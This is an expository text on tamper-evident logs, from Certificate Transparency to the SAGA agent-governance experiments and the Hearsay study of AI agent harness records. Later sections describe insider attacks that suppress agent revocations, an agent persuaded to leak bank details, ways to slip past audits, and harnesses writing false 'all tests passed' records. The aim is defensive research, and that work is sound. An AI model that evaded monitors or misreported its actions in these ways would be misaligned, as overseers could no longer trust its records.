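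In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The signatures were genuine, so a browser that trusted DigiNotar could not tell that the certificates were false. The owner of a targeted site might never have dealt with DigiNotar and had no public list of issued certificates to check. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of today's logs, describes the break-in as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

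### Publishing every certificate

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the original protocol. Before issuing a certificate, a CA can send a draft of it to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, and the CA includes the timestamps in the final certificate. Cloudflare reports that many modern browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs. A CA therefore has to publish its certificates if it wants those browsers to accept them.

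Anyone can then search the logs. A bank, or a monitoring service it hires, can look for certificates in the bank's name that the bank did not order. If it finds one, the bank can ask the CA to revoke the certificate, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the CA.

Certificate Transparency does not prevent a CA from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker may have some time to use one before monitors can see it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which formally replaced the 2013 specification, puts the longest delay before monitors can see a logged certificate at twice the publication period. With a 24-hour publication period, an attacker would have up to two days.

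The browser also relies on the log operator's promise, since a timestamp does not prove that the entry is in the log. The browser could ask the log for proof, but that would tell the operator which site the person was visiting. If the operator breaks the promise, anyone who holds the timestamp has the signed promise as evidence.

### A tree of fingerprints

The simple hash chain described for Kahuna would work badly for a log with a billion certificates. To confirm that an old entry belongs to the chain, an auditor has to recompute every link from that entry to the chain head. Certificate Transparency instead arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, so an auditor can check one entry without processing the others.

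Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log's software hashes each certificate to get L1 to L8, then hashes those fingerprints in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains:

```
                     R8
              /              \
         N1234                N5678
        /     \              /     \
      N12     N34          N56     N78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4       L5  L6  L7  L8
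```

For example, N12 = H(L1 ‖ L2) and R8 = H(N1234 ‖ N5678). The actual formula puts a 0 byte in front of each certificate and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair of fingerprints as a certificate. R8 is the tree head, which the log's operator signs. Like a chain head, it commits to all the entries, in this case eight.

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the tree. If an auditor has certificate 3 and the signed tree head, the log needs to supply only L4, N12 and N5678. The auditor hashes the certificate to get L3 and then computes:

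- N34 = H(L3 ‖ L4)
- N1234 = H(N12 ‖ N34)
- R8 = H(N1234 ‖ N5678)

If the result matches the signed head, certificate 3 is in the log. The auditor does not need to see the other seven certificates. To fake the proof, the operator would have to break the hash function.

A **consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head when the log held six entries. That head was R6 = H(N1234 ‖ N56). Now the log holds eight entries, and it supplies N1234, N56 and N78. The auditor first checks that N1234 and N56 still produce R6, and then uses the same two values to compute the new head:

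- N5678 = H(N56 ‖ N78)
- R8 = H(N1234 ‖ N5678)

If both heads match, the six old entries are unchanged. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 in the meantime, N1234 would differ in the new tree, and no single value would pass both checks.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to an inclusion proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a log of a billion certificates needs at most 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 fingerprints, or 31 for a billion entries. They credit Crosby and Wallach, who in 2009 proposed a "history tree" for tamper-evident logs that is essentially the same as theirs, except in how it handles a tree that isn't full.

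### Two histories

Both proofs compare a tree with its head, so an operator can pass every check while showing different trees to different people, which is called a split view. For example, a CA and a log operator conspiring against the bank could show a customer's browser a tree that contains a false certificate for the bank, and show the bank's monitor a tree without it. Each tree would grow properly, and every proof would work.

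The customer and the bank could expose the fraud by comparing tree heads, because the operator would have signed two different heads for the same log, but they have no reason to contact each other. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not solve this problem, so they treat each log as a trusted third party. Requiring timestamps from two logs makes the fraud harder, since the CA would need both operators to cooperate. *The Role OF VDRs in the VC Ecosystem* (Fasllija) refers to documented cases of split views in Certificate Transparency logs.

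Witnesses address the problem by signing tree heads before anyone relies on them. The log sends a witness its new head and a consistency proof from the last head the witness signed. The witness checks the proof, countersigns the new head and stores it in place of the old one. It doesn't need a copy of the log, so it needs few resources to run. It doesn't check whether the entries are legitimate, which remains the monitors' job.

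One honest witness can establish that a log has only grown, but it can't rule out a split view, in which the log shows a different version to another witness, so the number of signatures matters. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* demonstrates this with a service that publishes people's encryption keys by email address. The program that looks up a key accepts a tree head if at least two of three witnesses have signed it. Google's TrustFabric team, the privacy company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own organization, Geomys, each run one witness. Any two pairs of these witnesses share at least one member, and an honest witness would not sign conflicting heads.

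Geomys also runs the keyserver, which weakens this arrangement. If Geomys turned dishonest, it could sign two histories with its own witness, then get Google's signature on one and Mullvad's on the other. Google and Mullvad would each see a consistent log. A monitor could prevent this by requiring all three signatures, because Geomys would then need another witness to cheat as well. For a larger group, Valsorda advises that if users accept 3 signatures out of 10, monitors should regularly get at least 8, because any group of 3 must share a witness with any group of 8. A company that appoints its own witnesses would need to make the same calculation, and should not count a witness that it controls.

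### How far witnessing has spread

In December 2025 Valsorda described the Witness Network, a set of public witnesses that countersign heads for free. Log operators apply to join a shared list, which the witnesses load automatically. Collecting these signatures added less than a second to each update of the keyserver.

Much of this witness network was still experimental. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists 15 special-purpose witness devices held by trusted custodians, but the same Google team is responsible for all of them, so they are less independent than 15 witnesses from separate organizations would be. In April 2026, that team offered witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production, according to Transparency.dev. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*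 warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that an outage won't page anyone.

Browser makers are building countersigning into the next generation of certificates. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which logging is part of issuing a certificate. The CA adds each certificate to its own tree and signs the tree head, and the website presents a proof that its entry is in the tree. The main motive is to save space, because quantum-resistant signatures are large and one signed head can cover millions of certificates. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) also points out that a CA could no longer issue a certificate without including it in a public tree.

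That holds only if the tree is public, but a CA could sign a tree that nobody else has seen. *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like in Chrome!* (DeBlasio, 2026) explains that Chrome therefore plans to require a countersignature from a mirror, which keeps a full copy of the log. A different organization from the CA must operate the mirror. Apple's policy requires three countersignatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). A mirror offers more protection than a witness that holds only a head, because it can supply the entries if the original log disappears. Investigators of the Athens wiretapping lacked this kind of copy.

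Running these copies costs money, and DeBlasio says that finding enough capacity for today's logs has been difficult for years because operators have few incentives to run them. Chrome therefore expects each CA, at least initially, to run a mirror that the others can use. Google plans to start introducing the new certificates publicly in early 2027 and to open the program to more CAs in the third quarter.

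### What the logs have caught

Transparency.dev credits Certificate Transparency with catching tens of thousands of wrongly issued certificates and many with false dates. The figure comes from people who promote the logs, and it doesn't separate dangerous certificates from harmless mistakes. Still, the logs have exposed serious failures. In September 2015 Google found a draft certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had logged without Google's permission. Other failures at Symantec came to light, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting its old certificates.

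One drawback of an append-only log is that even an honest operator can't quietly repair a mistake. In 2025 a software bug put incorrect data into two entries of a log that IPng Networks had opened about two weeks earlier. Correcting the entries would have changed the tree head and looked the same as tampering, so IPng retired the log on September 8 and started a replacement.

Other people watch the log operators. The Chrome team decides which logs the browser accepts and monitors their behavior. Andrew Ayer, an independent monitor, has detected various log failures over the years and described the patterns at the 2025 conference. This arrangement resembles one of Hurwicz's answers to the problem that every guard needs another guard. Log operators help expose bad CAs, monitors expose bad logs, and browser makers can ruin either by no longer accepting what they sign.

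Browser makers then become the most important overseers, and Google is the most prominent of them. It makes Chrome, runs logs and witnesses, and owns a CA. Public logs at least let outsiders check some of its decisions. In December 2026, Chrome announced that from March 15, 2027, it would reject certificates from CAs that use a common type of key called P-256. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, used the logs to estimate that this affected about 23% of unexpired certificates, close to Chrome's own figure of 25%. Google's CA accounted for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points, so Google imposed most of the work on itself. That is encouraging, but Chrome was responding to a weakness in the cryptography, so the decision doesn't show how it would respond if Google's CA were caught misbehaving.

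### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 18, 2024, and August 26, 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates and its secret key could have posed as the service if the victim's device trusted Fina and the attacker could intercept the device's traffic.

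All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice them because it runs logs itself and offers customers a service that warns them about unexpected certificates. But that service failed to send alerts about certificates for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also receives so many legitimate certificates that its staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built adequate filters. It had therefore not turned on alerts for all of its own domains.

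Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and one posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's program for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. The company began investigating on September 3, after a message on a public mailing list, and identified nine of the certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. The first certificate had appeared more than 18 months before anyone raised the alarm, and the response then took about three days.

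Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and somebody had entered the wrong address. This is plausible, because the certificate Cloudflare reproduces names a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the domains on the twelve certificates did not exist. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* notes that people often misuse 1.1.1.1 in tests. Fina also revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, either because staff noticed the error or because they were testing revocation too. Fina says it destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

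Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not, which limited the danger. Fina said the certificates had been published because of its error. Cloudflare replied that publishing them was not the mistake, and that without the logs nobody could have found the problem.

Fina's certificates were made public partly by luck, because most programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1 do not require a certificate to be in a log. The certificates could have worked in those programs without being logged. A careless CA may still log certificates it issued by mistake, but an intruder like the one at DigiNotar would have strong reason not to. Cloudflare is now trying to extend the logging requirement to these programs.

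### Using the design inside a company

The cryptography would be easy to reuse in a private governance plane. Valsorda added a log, privacy protection and witnesses to the keyserver in fewer than 500 lines of code. The refund company would need outside witnesses more than a CA does, because it would probably write and store its own log, while in Certificate Transparency the CA and the log operator are usually separate organizations.

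**Confidentiality** is a harder problem. Although certificates are meant for public use, Laurie and colleagues warn that logs can reveal domain names an attacker would not otherwise have found. Thieves could learn from a public record of refund rules exactly how much they could claim without triggering a review, and a public record of wiretaps would do far more harm.

Ordinary hashes don't fully solve this, because an outsider could guess the entries, as with the refund limit. Valsorda's keyserver instead uses a verifiable random function, a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check with a public key. The company could publish these protected fingerprints and give the originals only to an auditor. It would have to store the originals carefully because, as Valsorda points out, an operator who loses an original looks the same as one who is hiding something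 malicious.

The witnesses would still learn how many entries there were and when the company added them. In a wiretapping system, a sudden burst of entries might alert a suspect who was watching the log. The police could hide the timing by publishing only one tree head a day, but an intruder could then exploit the same gap that admin-7 did with the midnight chain head.

**Finding people to monitor the log** may be the biggest difficulty. A bank can recognize a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but a customer of the refund company can't tell whether a $10,000 limit is correct. The closest equivalent to the bank is the administrator named on an entry. An independent service could send all administrators a daily list of the actions logged under their names, so admin-3 would notice an approval they never gave. This would help against stolen accounts, but not against two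 administrators working together. To catch them, the company would need an auditor or an outside customer with a reason to read the entries.

Cloudflare's experience suggests that even a motivated expert can fail to check a log's entries. A company's task should be easier in one respect, because it might make only a few dozen administrative changes a month, while Cloudflare handles an enormous number of certificates. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that it is easy to verify that a log is behaving correctly, assume that's enough, and forget to check whether the entries are malicious.

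**Enforcement** depends on software that rejects anything missing from the log. Browsers do this for certificates. The download tool for the Go programming language similarly checks an inclusion proof for every package, so package authors cannot opt out. The refund gateway could likewise accept only policies with an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. But the company runs the gateway and could switch off the check, whereas a CA has no control over people's browsers.

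The check would be stronger if someone outside the company performed it. The company's bank, for example, could refuse to pay a refund unless it came with proof that a logged policy allowed it. The bank would need a reason to do this. A browser maker risks little by dropping a small CA, but a bank that refused a customer's payments would risk losing the customer.

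## A compromised governance provider in the laboratory: the SAGA experiments

A company that can't persuade its bank to check every approval has to protect the service that gives the approvals. Researchers at Northeastern University have measured the overhead of several protections using SAGA, a research system in which a central service, the Provider, registers people and their AI agents and decides which agents may contact which. The original design assumes the Provider is trustworthy. In a later study, two of SAGA's designers and a colleague dropped that assumption, attacked the Provider from the inside, and compared four defenses.

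### How SAGA connects two agents

Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which both owners first register with the Provider, which asks an outside service to confirm that each is a real person. Bob gives the Provider his agent's network address, a stock of one-time keys and a policy listing who may contact his agent and how many keys each may have. One rule might allow 10 keys to any calendar agent at Alice's company, and a more specific rule might allow 15 to Alice's agent. The Provider applies the most specific rule that fits.

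When Alice's agent asks to contact Bob's, the Provider checks Bob's policy, gives Alice's agent the address and one key, and reduces Alice's allowance by one. Bob's agent accepts the key and returns an access token that is valid for a limited time and number of requests. The two agents then talk directly until the token runs out, after which Alice's agent has to go back to the Provider. Bob can block Alice's agent at any time by changing his policy, or deactivate his own agent.

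Bob signs the address and the keys, so the Provider can't substitute a different address without invalidating his signature. In the design, an outside certificate authority certifies Bob's signing key. But the prototype ran that authority as part of the Provider, so an intruder who controlled both could certify a false key.

Most other decisions belong to the Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that it follows the rules and that nobody can tamper with its registries. At worst, they assume, it is "honest-but-curious": it may study the traffic it handles but does not interfere. Under those assumptions, they tested eight kinds of attack by malicious agents. SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, the attacking agent had a valid token, and SAGA limited it to what the token allowed.

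### Sixteen attacks from the inside

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, assume that an attacker controls part of the Provider. They divide it into a protocol manager, which handles requests, an access control engine, which applies the contact policies, and a database. The manager and the engine together form the controller. An attacker inside could cause six kinds of harm:

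- locking people out, by corrupting or discarding their registrations
- admitting users without checking who they are, so that nobody can trace an agent's actions to a person
- stealing private data, such as email addresses and passwords
- stopping owners from changing or revoking their agents
- allowing contact that a policy forbids
- blocking contact that a policy permits

Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks that covered all six. Seven started in the protocol manager, two in the access control engine and seven in the database.

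One attack defeats revocation, SAGA's emergency means of stopping an agent. When an owner asks the Provider to revoke a misbehaving agent, the protocol manager reports success without forwarding the request to the database. The owner believes the agent is gone, but it stays in the registry, where other agents can still find it. A hash chain of database changes would pass every check because there was no change to record. If the Provider had to sign its confirmations, the owner would at least have evidence of the false one, much as a website does when a Certificate Transparency log breaks a signed promise to publish.

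Forbidden contact is dangerous because some agents are easy to persuade. In one transcript from the study, a malicious agent called Mallory asks Bob's agent for Bob's travel expenses, email address and bank account number, supposedly to arrange a reimbursement, and Bob's agent supplies all three. If the Provider had also skipped Mallory's identity check, Bob would have nobody to pursue. Rebuilding the Provider from a clean copy would restore the contact policy, but Mallory would still have the account number.

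### Replicas that have to agree

SAGA's designers had already suggested running the Provider on several machines with Raft, a method for keeping copies of a database consistent. Under Raft, a group of 2f + 1 machines keeps working if f of them crash, so three machines can tolerate one crash. But Raft assumes that any machine still running follows the rules. Byzantine fault tolerance allows for machines that misbehave in any way, such as giving different answers to different people, but it needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f such machines.

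Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain where the number comes from. Suppose f of n machines are dishonest. They may refuse to answer, so the group has to be able to act on n − f answers. But the missing answers might belong to honest machines that are merely slow, in which case f of the answers received could be false. The remaining n − 2f true answers must outnumber the false ones:

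n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

If one of three machines is dishonest, the group would have to act on two answers, one of which could be false. With four machines, one of them dishonest, the group acts on three answers, and at least two are true.

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one machine proposes an order for carrying out requests, and the machines exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that enough of them accept it. The client waits for f + 1 matching results from different machines, since at least one of those machines must be working correctly. If the proposing machine stalls, the others replace it. A Provider built this way would carry out a revocation even if one of its four machines ignored the request, and the owner wouldn't accept a false report of success from just one machine.

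The protection depends on the machines failing independently, so Castro and Liskov recommend giving each one different software, a different root password and a different administrator. As an invented example, suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of taking over any one machine. If the machines are independent, the chance of losing two or more out of four is about 1.4%. If one password opens all four and the intruder has a 5% chance of stealing it, four machines are no safer than one. An administrator with access to all four can also outvote everyone else.

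Separate machines can also share less obvious weaknesses. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) treats machines with the same hardware, operator or location as a group that an attacker may take over together. Its formula for how many machines a system needs uses the size of the largest group. Deciding which machines belong together still takes judgment, and the authors warn that machines that look independent may share an unknown flaw.

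Agreement among replicas also does not keep data private. Each machine has its own copy of the registry, so a single compromised one can leak everything while still voting correctly. Castro and Liskov mention secret sharing, which splits data so that no one machine can read it, but this suits only data that the service stores without using, and the Provider has to read a contact policy to apply it.

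### Reconciling requests with the database

Laws and colleagues also propose leaving the Provider as it is and watching it from outside. A trusted proxy records every request and response before the Provider's own software can touch them. A separate program, the verifier, reads the database's changes and matches them with the requests, as an auditor could have matched warrants with taps in a telephone exchange. Each request carries an identifier to make the matching possible. The verifier checks three things:

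- Every request that the Provider reported as successful must have led to the right change in the database.
- Every change in the database must have come from a request.
- Every response must agree with the policies and key allowances in force at that moment.

In the revocation attack, the verifier would find a request and a report of success but no matching change, and would raise an alarm. It would also check that every change had a matching request, which would expose an administrator who edited a contact policy directly in the database. Routine maintenance would set off the same alarm unless administrators also made those changes through recorded requests.

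A change takes a moment to reach the database, so the verifier has to wait before concluding that one is missing. Laws and colleagues set the wait at 100 milliseconds, long enough to make false alarms very rare between the east and west coasts of the United States. Even a very low rate can produce many false alarms on a busy system. In the conference slides *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) put the system's capacity at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute for key operations. At 100,000 a minute, a false alarm on one request in a million would mean 144 a day. That would be a serious nuisance if the operator rebuilt the Provider after each one, as Laws and colleagues envisage.

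In their test, a malicious controller mishandled 30% of requests for a minute, and the monitor caught every attack after a short delay. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the monitor checked the database's contents by querying it, and the database returned correct answers. A compromised database could have returned false ones. Laws and colleagues suggest that a production version read the files on disk instead, as the Athens investigators relied on raw memory dumps.

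The monitor would probably miss a user whom the Provider admitted without an identity check, because it compares the new database entry with the registration request, and both would look normal. But the outside identity service has its own record of the people it has verified, so it could act as a second writer. Laws and colleagues mention comparing that record with the Provider's user list as a way to recover from this attack, but an operator could also compare them every night and find the intruders sooner.

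### Test requests with known answers

Monitoring requires access to the Provider's machines, which ordinary users don't have. They can still test the Provider by sending requests to which they know the right answer. Laws and colleagues describe a round of four tests:

| What the auditor does | What an honest Provider does |
|---|---|
| Tries to register a user with invalid credentials | Refuses |
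| Registers an agent, revokes it, then tries to reach it | Reports no such agent |
| Registers two agents whose policies forbid contact, then has one request the other | Refuses |
| Registers two agents whose policies allow contact, then has one request the other | Hands over the address and a key |

A wrong answer shows that there is a fault, but not whether it lies in the controller or the database. It may not convince anyone else either, because an auditor who wanted the Provider shut down could invent a failure, and the Provider could deny a real one, unless it signs its answers.

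### How long an attacker could last

Suppose the auditor starts a round of m tests every δ seconds. The Provider mishandles each request with probability α, and a test detects mishandling with probability q. Laws and colleagues calculate the average time to detection as follows:

- A single test catches the Provider with probability αq and misses with probability 1 − αq.
- If the tests are independent, a whole round misses with probability (1 − αq)ᵐ.
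- A round therefore catches the Provider with probability 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ.
- The average number of rounds needed is 1 divided by that probability, just as it takes an average of six rolls to get a six with a fair die.

Multiplying by the length of a round gives:

Expected detection time = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

Laws and colleagues use four tests every 15 seconds and assume that a test always detects mishandling, so δ = 15, m = 4 and q = 1. If the Provider mishandles 5% of requests, a round of tests detects nothing with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. The expected time to detection is then 15 / 0.185, or about 81 seconds. If the Provider mishandles 1%, the expected time is 15 / 0.0394, or about 381 seconds.

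An unlucky auditor may wait much longer than the average, so the last column below shows how long it takes to be 99% sure of catching the Provider.

| Share of requests mishandled | Chance of detection per round | Expected time | Time for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 5% | 19% | 81 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 3.9% | 381 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 63 minutes | 4.8 hours |

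An attacker can last longer by mishandling fewer requests, but gains less than the table suggests, because the total number mishandled before detection does not increase. On a Provider that handles 1,000 requests a minute, an attacker who mishandles 5% of them gets through about 67 before detection, on average. At both 1% and 0.1%, the average is about 63.

The volume of traffic matters more. At 100,000 requests a minute, the same four tests would let about 6,300 mishandled requests through at the 1% rate, so the number of tests has to grow with the traffic. Laws and colleagues made test requests 25% of the total load in their performance measurements. At that level, an attacker who picked requests at random would mishandle an average of three genuine ones before hitting a test. Even three may be too many if one of them was meant to revoke a dangerous agent.

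### When the formula fails

All these figures assume that the Provider can't tell an auditor from other users. Laws and colleagues advise auditors to use the normal software, avoid recognizable accounts, and vary their timing and behavior. SAGA makes this advice hard to follow. An auditor who runs a round every 15 seconds completes 5,760 a day, and few ordinary users register and revoke an agent thousands of times. The auditor can't spread the tests over invented accounts, because each account must belong to a verified person. Many real users would have to share the work. Even then, a dishonest Provider could treat new agents honestly and mishandle only those more than a week old, and an auditor would need to keep test agents for weeks to catch it.

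The tests also have to be independent. If an attacker interferes only with revocations, only one of the four tests in each round is useful, and the expected detection time at a 5% rate rises from 81 seconds to 300. An attacker who learns that rounds start exactly every 15 seconds and take less than five could misbehave between them and avoid every test, which random timing would prevent.

The formula assumes that the Provider mishandles auditors' requests as often as everyone else's, so it doesn't hold when an attacker targets one user. If the Provider blocks only Bob's revocations, other people's tests will all succeed, however many they run. Bob's best protection is to revoke his own agent and then try to reach it from an account that the Provider doesn't associate with him.

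Laws and colleagues did not explore these difficulties in their laboratory test of auditing. They had the malicious controller attack all users alike and mishandle 30% of requests, enough that ordinary users would soon complain. They also left out identity-check attacks, so only three of the four tests could detect anything. They report about as many detections as their formula predicts, 3.6 in a minute. This result supports the arithmetic, but a stealthy attacker would try to break the assumptions behind it.

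### What the protection cost

Laws and colleagues ran their experiments on one 16-core computer, with separate containers standing in for the Provider's machines. The original SAGA used three copies of the RethinkDB database, synchronized by Raft. The version with voting replicas used four copies of BigchainDB, which is built for Byzantine fault tolerance. One workload refreshed agents' one-time keys in batches of 10, 100 or 1,000. In another, agents asked to contact each other. The researchers also estimated the delay users would notice if the agents and the Provider were spread across the United States, Europe and Asia.

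| Version | Throughput compared with the original | Delay added to a task |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAGA | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Under 0.34 seconds |
| Auditing | About 85% | Under 0.34 seconds |
| Voting replicas | About 1% | 2.45 seconds |
| Hybrid, with voting in one group out of ten | Not given | 0.63 seconds on average |

The throughput figures are for the most common kind of request. The 85% for auditing looks slightly high. If tests made up a quarter of the load and used as many resources as other requests, users would be left with 75% of the capacity. Either the tests used fewer resources than the average request, or the 85% includes some of them.

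The 1% figure leaves out part of the overhead, but it also reflects a slow choice of database. Laws and colleagues replicated only the database in these measurements, reasoning that it accounts for most of the overhead. Full protection would also require voting among copies of the controller, where nine of the 16 attacks began. A voting database alone would not have preserved the revocation that the protocol manager discarded.

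Other systems have added Byzantine fault tolerance with much smaller losses in performance, so a hundredfold loss is clearly not normal. Castro and Liskov's file service ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one on a standard benchmark in 1999. When Mishra and colleagues compared newer methods on a simple ledger, a version of Raft with signatures handled 520,000 transactions a second, and their own system, Pirateship, handled 345,000. Pirateship confirms each transaction quickly on the assumption that its secure hardware works, then checks it in the background as a Byzantine system would. It reached 88.6% of the throughput of Autobahn, a modern Byzantine protocol, which implies that Autobahn handled about three-quarters as many transactions as Raft. These systems did different work on different machines, so their results can't show what SAGA would achieve with Autobahn.

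The slowdown would affect users less than the operator. In the study's scheduling task, the language model's processing took 8.3 seconds, and voting replicas would lengthen the whole task from 9.2 seconds to about 11.4. Writing a blog post would take 37.6 seconds instead of 35.5. The operator, however, would need roughly 100 times the capacity to serve the same number of people.

The hybrid divides users and agents into groups, called shards, each with its own Provider. Sensitive agents go to a shard with voting replicas, and the rest go to lower-overhead shards with monitoring. Laws and colleagues calculated from the other measurements that the delay would average 0.63 seconds with one voting shard and nine monitored ones, about twice the original delay.

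Agents on the monitored shards would wait a little over 0.4 seconds, including routing, and agents on the voting shard would wait about 2.5 seconds, so hardly any would experience that average. The average also assumes that the voting shard can keep up. If it can handle only 1% as many requests as an ordinary shard, it would be overwhelmed long before the others were full, so the operator would have to reserve it for agents that seldom need the Provider. An agent that can approve large payments but makes new contacts only a few times a day would be a good candidate.

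### Where the trust went

Each defense takes some trust away from the Provider and places it somewhere else.

| Defense | Who or what must now be honest |
|---|---|
| Voting replicas | At least three of the four machines, and the people who administer them |
| Monitoring | The verifier, the proxy that feeds it, and whoever runs them |
| Auditing | The auditors, and anyone who knows which accounts they use |
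| Hybrid | The same parties on each shard, plus the router and whoever assigns agents to shards |

The change causes the most problems for monitoring. Laws and colleagues cite insiders at cloud companies as one reason to distrust the Provider, yet they expect the cloud operator to run the monitor. An insider there who controlled both the Provider and the monitor could suppress a revocation and the alarm about it. The monitor also reads and stores decrypted traffic. SAGA users send their passwords to the Provider, so unless the operator filters them out, an attacker could also steal them from the monitor's log.

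Users' tests can check the monitor without adding a second monitor, which would itself need checking. If a test reveals that a revocation never took effect and the monitor raised no alarm, then the monitor is also broken or compromised. The auditors must be independent of the cloud operator and publish their results where the operator can't remove them. The operator can also test the monitor by deliberately making an unauthorized change, just as Kahuna's customers could test their verifier with a forged entry.

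Laws and colleagues propose rebuilding a component from a trusted image once its compromise is detected. Whoever prepares that image then controls the new Provider, a risk familiar from Trivy and LiteLLM.

Designers of similar systems still tend to trust the central components. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to SAGA that resists attacks by quantum computers. It again assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, although its authors include the two SAGA designers who helped to attack the Provider. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) presents a design for tracing which agent delegated work to which. The design assumes that agents and networks may be malicious, but it trusts the registry of authorized operators and the software that verifies the evidence.

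Designers could also give the Provider less to decide. Bob's agent could keep its own copy of the contact policy and refuse Mallory even if the Provider let her through. Laws and colleagues point out that Mallory would still have Bob's address and a one-time key, and could try again under another name. But the Provider would then need a second accomplice to get her into the conversation, and Bob's agent would have a record of an attempt the Provider should have refused.

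## Whether an agent system's log is true: the Hearsay and Connexin tests

The record that Bob's agent keeps of a blocked contact will help him only if it is true. The program that runs an agent usually also writes the record of what the agent did. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed that record since, but if the program left out or invented a message, the chain preserves the error. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether somebody who wasn't there can detect such errors. The paper uses "hearsay" to mean a record backed only by its writer's word.

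### A valid chain on a false record

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs and records what happened. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the harness wrote the log itself. The other 13 had nothing similar.

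A language model did this audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. Two people rechecked some of the first model's verdicts on other questions and agreed with 26 of 33, one short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The split between thirteen and three is therefore a little uncertain, but neither model found a framework that met the full standard.

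The researchers then added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding tool, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, saying that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was certain in advance, because the hashes are computed from the record alone.

The records of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, are more worrying because they were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It does the same when a call includes a setting it doesn't recognize. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked at least one call the model had made. Altogether, 37 of 412 calls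 (9%) were missing.

SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so the gaps are mostly attempted actions rather than completed ones. But an auditor of a governance plane needs a record of the attempts too. If an agent requests a forbidden $50,000 refund alongside two ordinary ones, that request is a warning even though the refund was never paid.

Such gaps were much less common elsewhere. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record showed whether it was misleading.

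### What a careful reader notices

To measure what a reader can learn from a record, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt 14 programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, such as a trial-run option that wrote data anyway. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. The team did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used on only three of the harnesses.

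Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records from the first 140 runs. They had to name the fault the agent had worked on and quote the passages they relied on. They named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, respectively, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

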